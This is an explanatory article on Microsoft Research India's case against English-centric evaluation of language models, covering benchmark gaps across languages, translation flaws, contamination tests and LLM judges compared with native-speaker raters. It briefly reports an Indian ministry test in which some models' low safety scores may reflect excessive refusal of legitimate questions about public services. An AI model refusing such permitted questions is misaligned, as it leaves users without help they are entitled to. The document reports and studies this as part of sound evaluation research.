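# Microsoft Research India's critique of English-centric AI evaluation and development

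## The lab's argument and the performance gap behind it

English-centric evaluation means testing an AI model in English, or with tests translated from English, and assuming the results hold for other languages. Researchers at Microsoft Research India, the company's lab in Bengaluru, have argued against it for years. Sunayana Sitaram and Kalika Bali are behind most of this work. Sitaram, a principal researcher, led the lab's large multilingual tests. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she came to the subject from speech technology, with a 2015 doctoral thesis on pronunciation in low-resource languages. Bali, a senior principal researcher, has worked on language technology for more than two decades, and *Time* magazine named her to its first TIME100 AI list in 2023.

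The systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to continue a text by training on huge amounts of writing, and can therefore answer questions, translate or summarise on request. Developers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One of the most popular, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. Many real questions have no single right answer, and for those developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers in place of a person. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data (examples to which people have attached the right answers), however many people speak it.

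### The argument

No single publication from the lab sets out the whole case, so the version below is reconstructed from several papers and talks, mainly Sitaram's *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, a keynote at a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

1. Language models do worse outside English, and worst in low-resource languages.
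2. English scores, and tests translated from English, hide this.
3. LLM judges do not repair the problem, since outside English they agree poorly with human raters and tend to score too generously.
4. People who speak a language notice failures that both the tests and the judges miss.

So speakers should help to write the tests, judge the answers and build the models.

Sitaram illustrates the fourth premise with a police officer in India who is on foot all day and asks a chatbot for exercises to ease knee pain. The chatbot suggests a Nordic track and stretches against wall-mounted bars. The answer reads well, but a local reader sees at once that the equipment is uncommon in India and that police workplaces there rarely have such bars.

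The lab's support for the later premises includes an October 2026 audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks and two rating projects in India, PARIKSHA and Samiksha. Its call to build models with speakers draws heavily on Bali's case for developing language technology with communities. But much of the argument depends on the first premise, because if models did equally well in every language, relying on English scores would miss little. That premise is also the most likely to become outdated, since every new model changes the numbers.

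### Six classes of languages

The lab expects a gap because models learn from data and most languages have hardly any. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which Bali co-wrote, sorted almost 2,500 languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data they had. It measured labelled data by the number of datasets in two standard catalogues, LDC and ELRA, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages. Each dataset counted as one regardless of its size, because tasks need very different amounts of data. A competitive translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system needs around 100,000.

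| Class | Name | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The lowest class contains 88% of the languages, spoken by about a billion people. These languages are absent from all the resources counted, and Joshi and colleagues expected pre-training on raw text, then a new method, to leave them further behind because virtually no raw text existed in them.

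Having few speakers explains at most part of the gap. The paper opens by comparing two official languages of similar size. One has 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in the catalogues, while the other has 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 items.

These measures are coarse because page counts do not reflect quality and the catalogues omit datasets shared elsewhere. Still, the classes imply that performance should fall as one moves down the table, which later studies could check.

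### MEGA and MEGAVERSE

*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) was the lab's first broad evaluation of generative models. It tested three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, on 16 existing datasets covering about 70 languages, though not every model was tested on every dataset. It compared them with the open model BLOOMZ and some older systems trained for particular tasks.

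The clearest figures come from XNLI, a dataset in 15 languages. The model sees two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing would score about 33%. Professional translators produced the non-English versions, so the questions are the same in every language. GPT-4 got 84.9% right in English, 79.5% in French, 72.0% in Hindi, 70.9% in Swahili and 68.1% in Urdu. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell much further, from 76.2% in English to 49.1% in Urdu. Across tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo did best on Germanic languages and on languages in the Latin script. Script doesn't fully explain the differences, since on XNLI GPT-4 did as well in Greek as in German, and Swahili, which uses Latin letters, came near the bottom.

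On XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with two options per question, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 97.8% in English and 54.6% in Quechua, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Tokenization is one possible cause of the gap. A language model reads text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary that a tokenizer splits the text into. The GPT models' tokenizer broke words in many non-Latin scripts into far more pieces than it did English words. Ahuja and colleagues found that it produced substantially more tokens than the tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, for the same Hindi sentences.

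Splitting words into many tokens leaves the model with fragments that carry little meaning, and it uses up the limited number of tokens the model can take in at once. For many languages, the question-answering examples did not fit within text-davinci-003's 4,096-token limit, so the researchers had to shorten the passages. The paper presents tokenization as one likely cause of the performance gap but does not separate its effect from that of scarce training data.

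Another result suggests that the older models often struggled more with the language than with the task. When the researchers used Bing to translate Hindi XNLI questions into English first, text-davinci-003's score rose from 47.6% to 63.3%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose only about four points. So the newer models in this study already handled other languages better.

Two features of the design complicate the comparison with English. First, for each task the team chose the instruction that worked best on English questions and used it for all languages, which probably favoured English somewhat. Second, the clearest comparisons depend on translated tests. TyDiQA's creators collected questions separately in each language, so GPT-4's scores of 81.8 in Swahili and 72.9 in English don't show that it knew Swahili better. Measuring a gap directly requires the same questions in every language, which in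 practice usually means translating them. The lab's best evidence for its first premise therefore comes from the kind of test that its second premise criticises.

The two premises are compatible only because failure on an imported exam question supports a firmer conclusion than success does. If a model fails a well-translated question in Urdu, something is wrong with its Urdu, but a model that passes may still have learned nothing about how people in Lahore live.

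*MEGAVERSE* (Sanchit Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier evaluation led by Kabir Ahuja to 22 datasets and 83 languages. The new datasets included AfriQA, a set of questions in African languages, and IN22, a translation test for Indian languages. Besides GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, it tested nine more text models, including Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral.

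All models did best in English on XNLI, but model size mattered a lot. The large commercial models held up fairly well in low-resource languages, whereas the Llama 2 models scored zero in every language of IndicXNLI, the Indian-language version of XNLI. On TyDiQA, smaller models dropped much further from their English scores. The study also found signs that several models' training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination, so some of the good multilingual scores may be inflated.

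### The gap in 2026

Three years is a long time in this field, but in late 2025 Sitaram still spoke of a "clear and substantial gap". In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Cohere similarly found large shortfalls in capability and safety beyond a handful of dominant languages. The natural objection is that better models are closing the gap without any of the reforms the lab wants.

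There is now good evidence for that. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, reports each model's score in each language as a percentage of its English score. The table compares the page's November 2026 figures with those from its October 2025 version.

| Language | Claude Opus 4 (2025 page) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 page) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) |
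|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The strongest listed model's score in Yoruba went from a fifth below its English score to 1.5% below. The pages use different translated versions of MMLU, so the comparison is inexact, but no plausible difference between the tests would explain so large a change. The *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also shows a small gap. It scores Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95 in English, 94 in Hindi and 93 on average across the languages tested.

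The progress extends beyond translated questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical report published in September, gives an average of 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Its text does not break this score down by language, so the model could still be weak in one of them.

On this kind of test, then, the first premise is close to false for the best models. It is less false for the small, cheap ones: Haiku 5.5 still loses 13% in Yoruba. And figures this near the ceiling flatter the weaker language a little. Suppose a model gets 95% right in English. At 98.5% of that score it gets 93.6% right, which sounds like nothing, yet its errors go up from 5 in a hundred to 6.4. (Even that is at the edge of what the data can show, since Anthropic excludes up to 1.7% of the questions from a score because safety filters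 blocked them or the model left them unanswered.)

The bigger reservation is that a multiple-choice exam tests whether a model can read a question and pick an answer, not whether it can write Yoruba. In 2026, the performance gap is clear when models must write in a low-resource language or work through evidence in one.

Translation results support the objection that the gap is narrowing, but also the lab's point that low-resource languages still lag. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, tracks models by release date on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had little room to improve.

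A harsher test translates a text through a sequence of languages and back, then scores how much of the original survives. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a steep drop from high-resource sequences to low-resource African and South American ones, with most models' scores collapsing. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on the high-resource sequences and 75.4 on the low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Errors can accumulate over a sequence, so these scores probably exaggerate the damage in any single translation.

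The gap is smaller in reading comprehension. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five recent models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages, and scored how much their answers overlapped with reference answers. The average score was 0.456 in English and 0.077 lower in the other languages, a loss of about a sixth. The loss generally grew from the better-resourced to the worse-resourced of Joshi and colleagues' language classes, as the lab would predict. Claude Sonnet 5 had both the best English score and the largest loss, so the English ranking was a poor guide to which model would lose least in other languages. Portuguese has plenty of text, but its loss was still 0.061, most of the average, so scarcity of data seems to explain only the remainder.

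Smaller and older studies fit this picture but add little certainty. Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, put 50 handwritten questions to eight models and found accuracy 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The answers stayed fluent while their content got worse, which is a problem for users who cannot check them. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models consistently performed better in English than on average across African languages. However, the models it covers include the now dated Gemini 2.0, and even that model matched its English results in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic when it only had to sort texts by topic.

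The other reservation is coverage, since the version of MMLU that Anthropic now uses spans 42 languages, under 2% of those that Joshi and colleagues classified. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge by more than 350 researchers, covers many more. In one part, native speakers checked translations of the same 103 questions into 131 language varieties. The top commercial models average above 90% across the benchmark's languages, but on the translated questions the best commercial model has a gap of 68 points between its best and worst languages. It therefore scored at most 32% in its worst language, where guessing among the four options would earn 25%.

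## What multilingual tests miss in capability and safety

The lab's second premise is that English scores and translated tests hide failures in other languages, which is a claim more about tests than about models. Its main support is an October 2026 audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, including Sitaram. The title echoes the 2020 paper that sorted languages into six classes.

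The audit covers 51 multilingual benchmarks. Because 22 of them bundle or mix datasets, the team split the collection into 242 datasets in 219 languages and mostly counted dataset–language pairs, so XNLI in Urdu and XNLI in Greek count separately. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the paper behind each benchmark. It recorded which languages the datasets covered, whether the questions were translated, whether native speakers had annotated them, and whether they were culturally grounded, meaning that they reflect the norms, knowledge and circumstances of the language's speakers. It gave a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each answer. Human reviewers then checked the entries against the papers and dataset pages.

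The team judged the 51 benchmarks on coverage (which languages and tasks they include), representativeness (where the questions come from and whose lives they reflect) and rigor (whether the scoring is sound and the items have stayed out of training data). The benchmarks came from literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories rather than a random sample, and 15 of them are for Indian languages, so the percentages describe the wider field only roughly.

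### Coverage

The tests cover 219 languages, but very unevenly. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while 48 languages appear in only one, so nobody can check those results against another dataset. The audit found tests for only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

The paper gives those 48 languages as 37% of the total, but 48 out of 219 is 22%. An April 2026 draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues lists 82 languages (37%) that appear in a single benchmark and 48 (22%) that appear in a single dataset. The later text mistakenly pairs the dataset count with the benchmark percentage.

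The difference in tasks is larger. The audit sorts tests into 15 types, such as translation, mathematics and safety. Its ten Winner languages (the 2020 classification had seven) have tests for a median of 14 types, while the 160 languages in the three lowest classes typically have tests for one to three. For the Left-Behinds, translation and sentiment or other classification make up 54% of all pairs, while coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. A model can therefore have a published score in one of these languages even though nobody has tested whether it can follow instructions in that language.

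If models failed in those languages, few people would learn of it from a benchmark, though none of this proves that they do fail.

### Translation and cultural grounding

Translation from English produced 56% of the dataset–language pairs. Another 36% are original work in the language, and the remaining 8% are partial adaptations.

The balance is much better when counted by dataset, with 35% translated and 53% original. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, likewise found that 61.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed involved no translation. The two counts differ because one English test can be translated into forty languages, while an original test usually covers few. The pair count is the better guide to what a speaker of a given language will find. Only about 20% of the Left-Behinds' pairs are native, against about 40% for the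 Winners.

A perfectly translated test can still measure the wrong knowledge. An MMLU question covers the principle the Supreme Court established in Marbury v. Madison. The answer is judicial review, the power of American courts to strike down laws that violate the constitution. In flawless Marathi, the question is still about American legal history, and for a reader in Pune "the Supreme Court" is the one in New Delhi. A correct answer shows that a model can read Marathi and recall American law, but not that it can answer questions about anything a student in Maharashtra has to learn.

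*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compares this question with one from an Indian exam about a Maharashtra government decision of November 2001 that changed education in the state. Most of the test comes from such exams. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, averaged 74.7%, and models did worse on the arts, law and government than on science. A translated MMLU would miss that kind of weakness, though the best models have since passed 90% on MILU.

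MILU also shows that translated questions can still be culturally grounded. Where a subject had too few questions in a language, the team translated more from MILU's own English section. About 83% of the Punjabi questions were translated this way, but the English originals also came from Indian exams.

Many translations contain errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a strong model translates English tests into Indian languages with only a general instruction. (AI4Bharat is an Indian research group that also helped build MILU.) If a science question asks for all of the following *except* one, a translation may lose the "except", which changes the correct answer. A genetics question offers the options R, rr, Rr and RR, some of which can become identical in a script without capital letters. Such translations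 generally read well, so the errors are easy to overlook.

The same team then tried a more careful process, with separate instructions for each benchmark, an automated check and a round of corrections. Native speakers reviewed translations that had passed the automated check and still rejected 26.9% of them. The share they judged valid ranged from 95.9% in Nepali to 46.6% in Tamil. Common faults included mistranslations, as well as English terms left untranslated or only respelled, a typical form of translationese (the unnatural wording that translation produces). Such errors can lower scores, so a careless translation may also make a model look worse in Tamil than it is.

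To gauge how much all this distorts the ranking of models, Wu and colleagues compared the order of 30 models on eight benchmarks with their order on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. A correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Some of the results for Chinese are below, along with those for a ninth test, CMMLU, which the team tried only in that language.

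| Test | Origin of the Chinese questions | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translation | 0.86 |
| ARC (science) | Google Translate | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Original | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Human translation | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Google Translate | 0.47 |
| XQuAD (reading) | Translation | 0.11 |

How well a test matches users' votes seems to depend more on its subject than on whether it is translated, presumably because a fraction means the same in Chinese, while the American constitution is less relevant outside the United States. Supporters of the lab's view can cite real Chinese exam questions, which match users' votes better (0.68) than either translation of MMLU (0.47 and 0.49). But that comparison covers only one language, and a science test translated with Google Translate does better than all three. Across all five languages in the study,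 the science and mathematics tests reached about 0.70 to 0.85. Those languages (Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian) all have plenty of data, so the result may not hold for Odia or Yoruba.

A test's format also affects which weaknesses it reveals. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared ten open models and found that Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B did best on a corrected version of MILU, an exam built from Indian questions, with 90.1% against 87.6% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. But on an Indian-language version of AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, an LLM judge rated the quality of Nemotron's language at 2.79 and Gemma's at 4.92. The judge was Google's Gemini, which may favour a Google model, but a translation test scored by overlapping characters also ranked Gemma higher. The translated writing test therefore revealed a weakness that the Indian exam did not, which doesn't fit well with the lab's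 premise that translation is part of the problem.

Original questions can also be flawed. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat reviewed MILU's 79,617 questions, they dropped 3,567 and repaired 751. Most of the dropped questions were incomplete, and 480 referred to a missing figure or passage. Three models gained 1.4 to 1.6 points on the corrected version, with larger gains in languages that had more errors, so flaws in the test caused some of the apparent weakness in Indian languages.

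The team also examined IndicIFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. Part of its scoring code replaced letters outside the basic Latin alphabet with random Latin ones and still returned a normal-looking score. The part of IndicIFEval written directly in Indian languages had more flagged items than the translated part.

### Contamination

Contamination does the most harm in languages that have only one dataset, because there is no other test to reveal that a score is inflated. Translated tests can also be contaminated through the original, since a model that has trained on an English test has in effect seen the answers to the Urdu version.

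Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for it in seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, using two tools. The paraphrase test, STAMP, comes from Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*. Before releasing a test, its author has a language model rewrite every question several times. Each rewriting carries a different watermark, a slight statistical tilt towards certain words. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, anyone with access to a model's word probabilities can measure its perplexity on each version, which is lower the more predictable the model finds the text. For each question one calculates

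d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

These differences should average about zero if the model was never trained on the test. If they are reliably negative, its training data probably included the public version.

The method requires all versions to have the same origin, but the audit didn't meet this requirement. Its benchmarks were already public, so the team compared the original questions with nine new paraphrases by a Qwen model. Rastogi and colleagues say their method can't be applied to text already published. They also warn against comparing human writing with machine paraphrases, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text whether or not they have seen it before. In the audit, that bias would tend to hide contamination.

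*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) uses a simpler recognition quiz, DCQ. It shows a model a test item, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these", and the model must pick the exact original. In the paper's example, a hotel chain either "announced" that it was "investing" £35m or "revealed" that it was "allocating" the money. A model that has never seen the sentence should pick the original by chance, about 20% of the time. Because models also favour certain answer positions, a preliminary quiz without the original identifies the positions a model rarely picks, and the original is then placed there.

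| Dataset | Released | Model–language pairs flagged by STAMP | DCQ recognition, overall | DCQ, English | DCQ, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| AfriMGSM | 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 1.7% | 17.5% | 26.1% | 16.6% |
| MILU | 2024 | 0.0% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 18.6% |

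PAWS-X, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, looks badly contaminated on both measures, and earlier studies had found contamination in nine of ten models. MILU looks clean, with nothing flagged and recognition near chance, but only three of the seven models had much opportunity to train on it. It appeared in November 2024, after one of the models had been released and a month before three others were. Its questions had already been on exam websites, which might explain why the models recognised the English ones so often.

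The low STAMP figures are also suspicious, because at the threshold the team used, a sound test should flag about 5% of clean cases by chance. STAMP flagged none of 77 for MILU, and 15 of about 1,250 for FLORES, a set of translated sentences, where chance alone should produce about 60. A likely reason is the models' preference for machine-written text, which would bias the test towards finding nothing.

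Both tools probably get weaker in low-resource languages because each relies on another language model to write the variants. Clumsy paraphrases add noise to STAMP. In the quiz, the altered versions differed from the originals by 48.1% for Global MMLU in English but by only 5.8% for AfriMGSM in Amharic, where the options were so similar that models could do little but guess. As Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, a low score in Amharic may therefore reflect the quiz's weakness rather than an uncontaminated test. The quiz is also fragile in English, where changing only the dataset's name in the instructions moved one model's recognition of the same 100 questions by 23 points. There is thus good evidence that PAWS-X is contaminated, but not that newer tests are clean.

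### Safety and bias

Safety tests outside English are scarce. Uppadhyay and colleagues count roughly 25 dataset–language pairs for safety in all, but their own percentages imply about 100. The Winners class alone accounts for 25 (7% of its 360 pairs), and a chart in the April draft gives the percentages for the other classes. Only about eight of the 100 pairs are in the two lowest classes, which contain 65% of the languages.

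In an earlier paper from the lab, *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) surveyed research on bias and found that most of it concerned English. They argued that nobody could build datasets for every culture and every kind of bias. Hada, Gadiraju and Gumma (2024) ran into this difficulty in *Akal Badi ya Bias* when they looked for examples of gender bias in Hindi. Existing methods for finding biased sentences did not work well, so they turned to field studies with rural and low-income women, whose views of what counts as biased varied.

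India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026), in *Inspect India Evals*, points out that BBQ, a standard American bias test, covers nine social categories but not caste. Even a perfect Hindi version would not test for caste bias, because translation doesn't add categories that the original lacks.

Sitaram cites a 2024 study in 17 languages in which models produced more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of one open model on the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other five languages, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The sample is small and an automatic classifier decided which answers were unsafe, so the differences among those five languages mean little, but the gap between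 them and English is less likely to be due to chance.

Governments have begun to run such tests, and they also rely on translation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a January 2026 report, describes a joint exercise in ten languages by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. It concludes that people must still check the LLM judge, especially on subtle harms. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the exercise used over 6,000 translated prompts, and Kenya rated the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures.

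The best illustration of the lab's premise comes from the Indian ministry, which tested five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Every model refused all 50 harmful requests in English and four Indian languages. This is good evidence against a large refusal gap between languages, at least for plainly harmful requests in widely spoken ones. But on questions about India's digital public services, such as the Aadhaar identity system and UPI payments, the same models' safety scores ranged from 20% to 100%. Some of the low scores may reflect excessive caution, since this test also penalises refusals of legitimate questions. Either way, the translated requests alone would not have revealed these differences between the models.

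## Native speakers and language models as judges

The lab's third premise is that LLM judges, though fast and cheap, are unreliable outside English. Hada, Gumma and colleagues first warned of this in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), where LLM judges gave higher scores than people did. The lab's fourth premise is that people who speak a language notice failures that tests and LLM judges miss.

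### PARIKSHA

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge with native speakers in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, without translating: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. The study covered 30 models, 12 to 20 of them in each language.

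The raters worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in every state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. They rated answers on smartphones and earned 10 rupees for each judgment, which took about five minutes. All were native speakers, but the researchers collected no other information about them, so it is unclear how many of them were rural or poor.

The raters did two kinds of task. In direct scoring, a rater sees one answer and marks its language (0 to 2), how well it does what the question asked (0 to 2) and whether it is free of invented claims (0 or 1), for a total out of 5. In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question, without the models' names, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings R gives the chance that A beats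 B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In Hindi, people's choices gave GPT-4o a rating of 1607 and Llama-3 70B 1457. The 150-point gap means there is about a 70% chance that a rater prefers GPT-4o.

Three people judged each of about 30,000 items, for roughly 90,000 human judgments. A version of GPT-4 judged the same items. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

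| Questions | Pairwise, between people | Pairwise, people and judge | Direct, between people | Direct, people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In pairwise comparison, the language model's ratings agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with each other. Agreement was much lower in direct scoring, especially on cultural questions. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers compared the model with the combined verdict of three people, which varies less than one person's opinion and is easier to match.

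The scores for Llamavaad, a model tuned for Hindi, show what weak agreement can look like. They are averages over its 20 Hindi answers.

| Rater | Language (of 2) | Task (of 2) | No invented claims (of 1) | Total (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 4.75 |

Human judges marked all 20 answers as failing on invented claims, while GPT-4 passed all of them. In Odia, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0 out of 5 from human judges and 4.60 from GPT-4.

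Pairwise comparison hides this leniency but doesn't remove it, since a judge that rates every answer highly still has to choose. When people found invented content in both answers, they picked a winner in 53% of cases, whereas GPT-4 picked one in 87%.

GPT-4 and people agreed more closely on how to rank whole models. Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.76 for pairwise comparison. This means that GPT-4 and people ordered about 88% of pairs the same way. For direct scoring, tau was 0.65, with a low of 0.43 in Bengali. GPT-4 was therefore fairly good at judging which of two models was better in an Indian language, but poor at judging whether either was good enough to use.

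Watts and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 favours its own answers, because its rank rose by an average of 1.4 places when it was the judge. This evidence is weak, since Google's small Gemma 7B rose by 1.3 places under the same judge.

In *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024), Gumma, Raghunath and colleagues tested language models on real questions that Indian patients had asked a medical chatbot. Several models tuned for Indian languages did poorly on questions in those languages.

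### The Samiksha pilot

The next project, Samiksha, began by asking local organisations what to test. Microsoft Research India ran the pilot from June to August 2025 with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a group that wants the public to have more say in how AI is tested and governed. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) presented the pilot in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction.

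In the first phase, the researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations that work in health, four of which already ran chatbots. They used the interviews to identify eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older people, and to develop a set of criteria for a good answer.

In the second phase, 15 data workers (people paid to create or rate data) wrote 810 health questions, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The team also had workers adapt 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs, but dropped these questions because many made little sense outside their original conversations.

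In the third phase, 23 native speakers, twelve of whom had also written questions, rated the answers of three models: India's Sarvam-M, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The raters scored each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and separately chose between two answers at a time. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also did both tasks, as LLM judges.

One Hindi question begins, in translation, "Elderly women at home say that children should be breastfed immediately after birth". The writer says hospital doctors prevent this and asks what the family should do. Standard medical advice is to start breastfeeding within an hour of birth, which supports the older women, but a model might assume that the doctors are right and the women are repeating folklore. A useful answer also requires some understanding of how much authority older women have in an Indian household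 and how a family could raise the matter with hospital staff.

The 15 workers who wrote the questions were not typical of everyone a health chatbot might serve. They were 19 to 36 years old, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had been to university. The researchers' examples may also have influenced their questions, since several workers wrote about rat bites after seeing a sample question about snakebite.

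In the standalone scores, both model judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's scores were lower and more varied. The overall order was broadly the same, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. On individual answers, though, the judges' scores correlated only weakly with people's, at about 0.13, compared with 0.40 with each other. Agreement was weakest on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's correlation with people was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

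Pairwise choices reversed the top two models. People preferred Qwen3 and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. (One figure caption attributes that preference to both judges, but by the paper's own results Sarvam-M also chose Qwen3, over itself.)

Leniency would explain part of the low correlation of 0.13, because a judge that gives almost everything full marks produces scores that vary too little to correlate strongly with others. Leniency can't be the whole explanation, since the two judges both gave scores near the maximum and still had a correlation of 0.40 with each other.

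Disagreement among the raters would also lower the figure. If two people's scores had a correlation of only 0.20, even a judge that captured their shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20) with either of them. Hamna and colleagues don't report agreement between their raters, so it is unclear how far 0.13 falls below the achievable maximum. PARIKSHA reports agreement both between people and with the judge. Its kappas for direct scoring, 0.49 and 0.31 respectively, remain the lab's best evidence for the third premise.

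### The full Samiksha study

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues extended the method to four fields (health, law, education and finance) and eleven languages: Indian English, Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Native speakers wrote 23,785 questions, and 17 models answered them. The team excluded three models from the human ratings because their output was inconsistent or unusable. People made about 150,000 assessments of the other 14.

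The scoring had changed since the pilot. Raters ticked any faults in content and in language, and an answer got 3 points in each category for no faults, 2 for one and 1 for two or more. They also rated how far they would trust the answer and how well it reflected their local context. The answer's score was the average of the four marks, from 1 to 3. Four open models served as judges: Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M.

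LLM judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, but people ranked it last, which Bhat and colleagues call the "GPT-5 paradox". Simple self-preference can't explain the result because none of the judges was an OpenAI model. The researchers suspect that LLM judges reward something in GPT-5's style that people value less. Its answers tended to be long, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India.

But when people compared answers in pairs, they ranked GPT-5 second of the 14 models, just behind Gemma-3-27B, and first in Kannada and Telugu. The paradox therefore arises partly because two ways of asking people gave different results. Ticking faults probably lowers the scores of long answers, which have more room for them, and two small slips lose as many points as a complete failure. Someone who sees the same long answer next to a thinner one may still prefer it. The standalone scores were also close, with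 the top model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, at 2.68 and GPT-5 at about 2.43.

GPT-5 also has a large effect on the main figure for agreement between people and judges, a Kendall's tau of 0.27. If that figure compares the standalone rankings of the 14 models, as it appears to, the two rankings order about 33 of the 91 pairs of models differently. GPT-5 accounts for 13 of those pairs because it is first in one ranking and last in the other. Without it, tau would be about 0.49, which indicates much less disagreement but is still well below PARIKSHA's 0.65.

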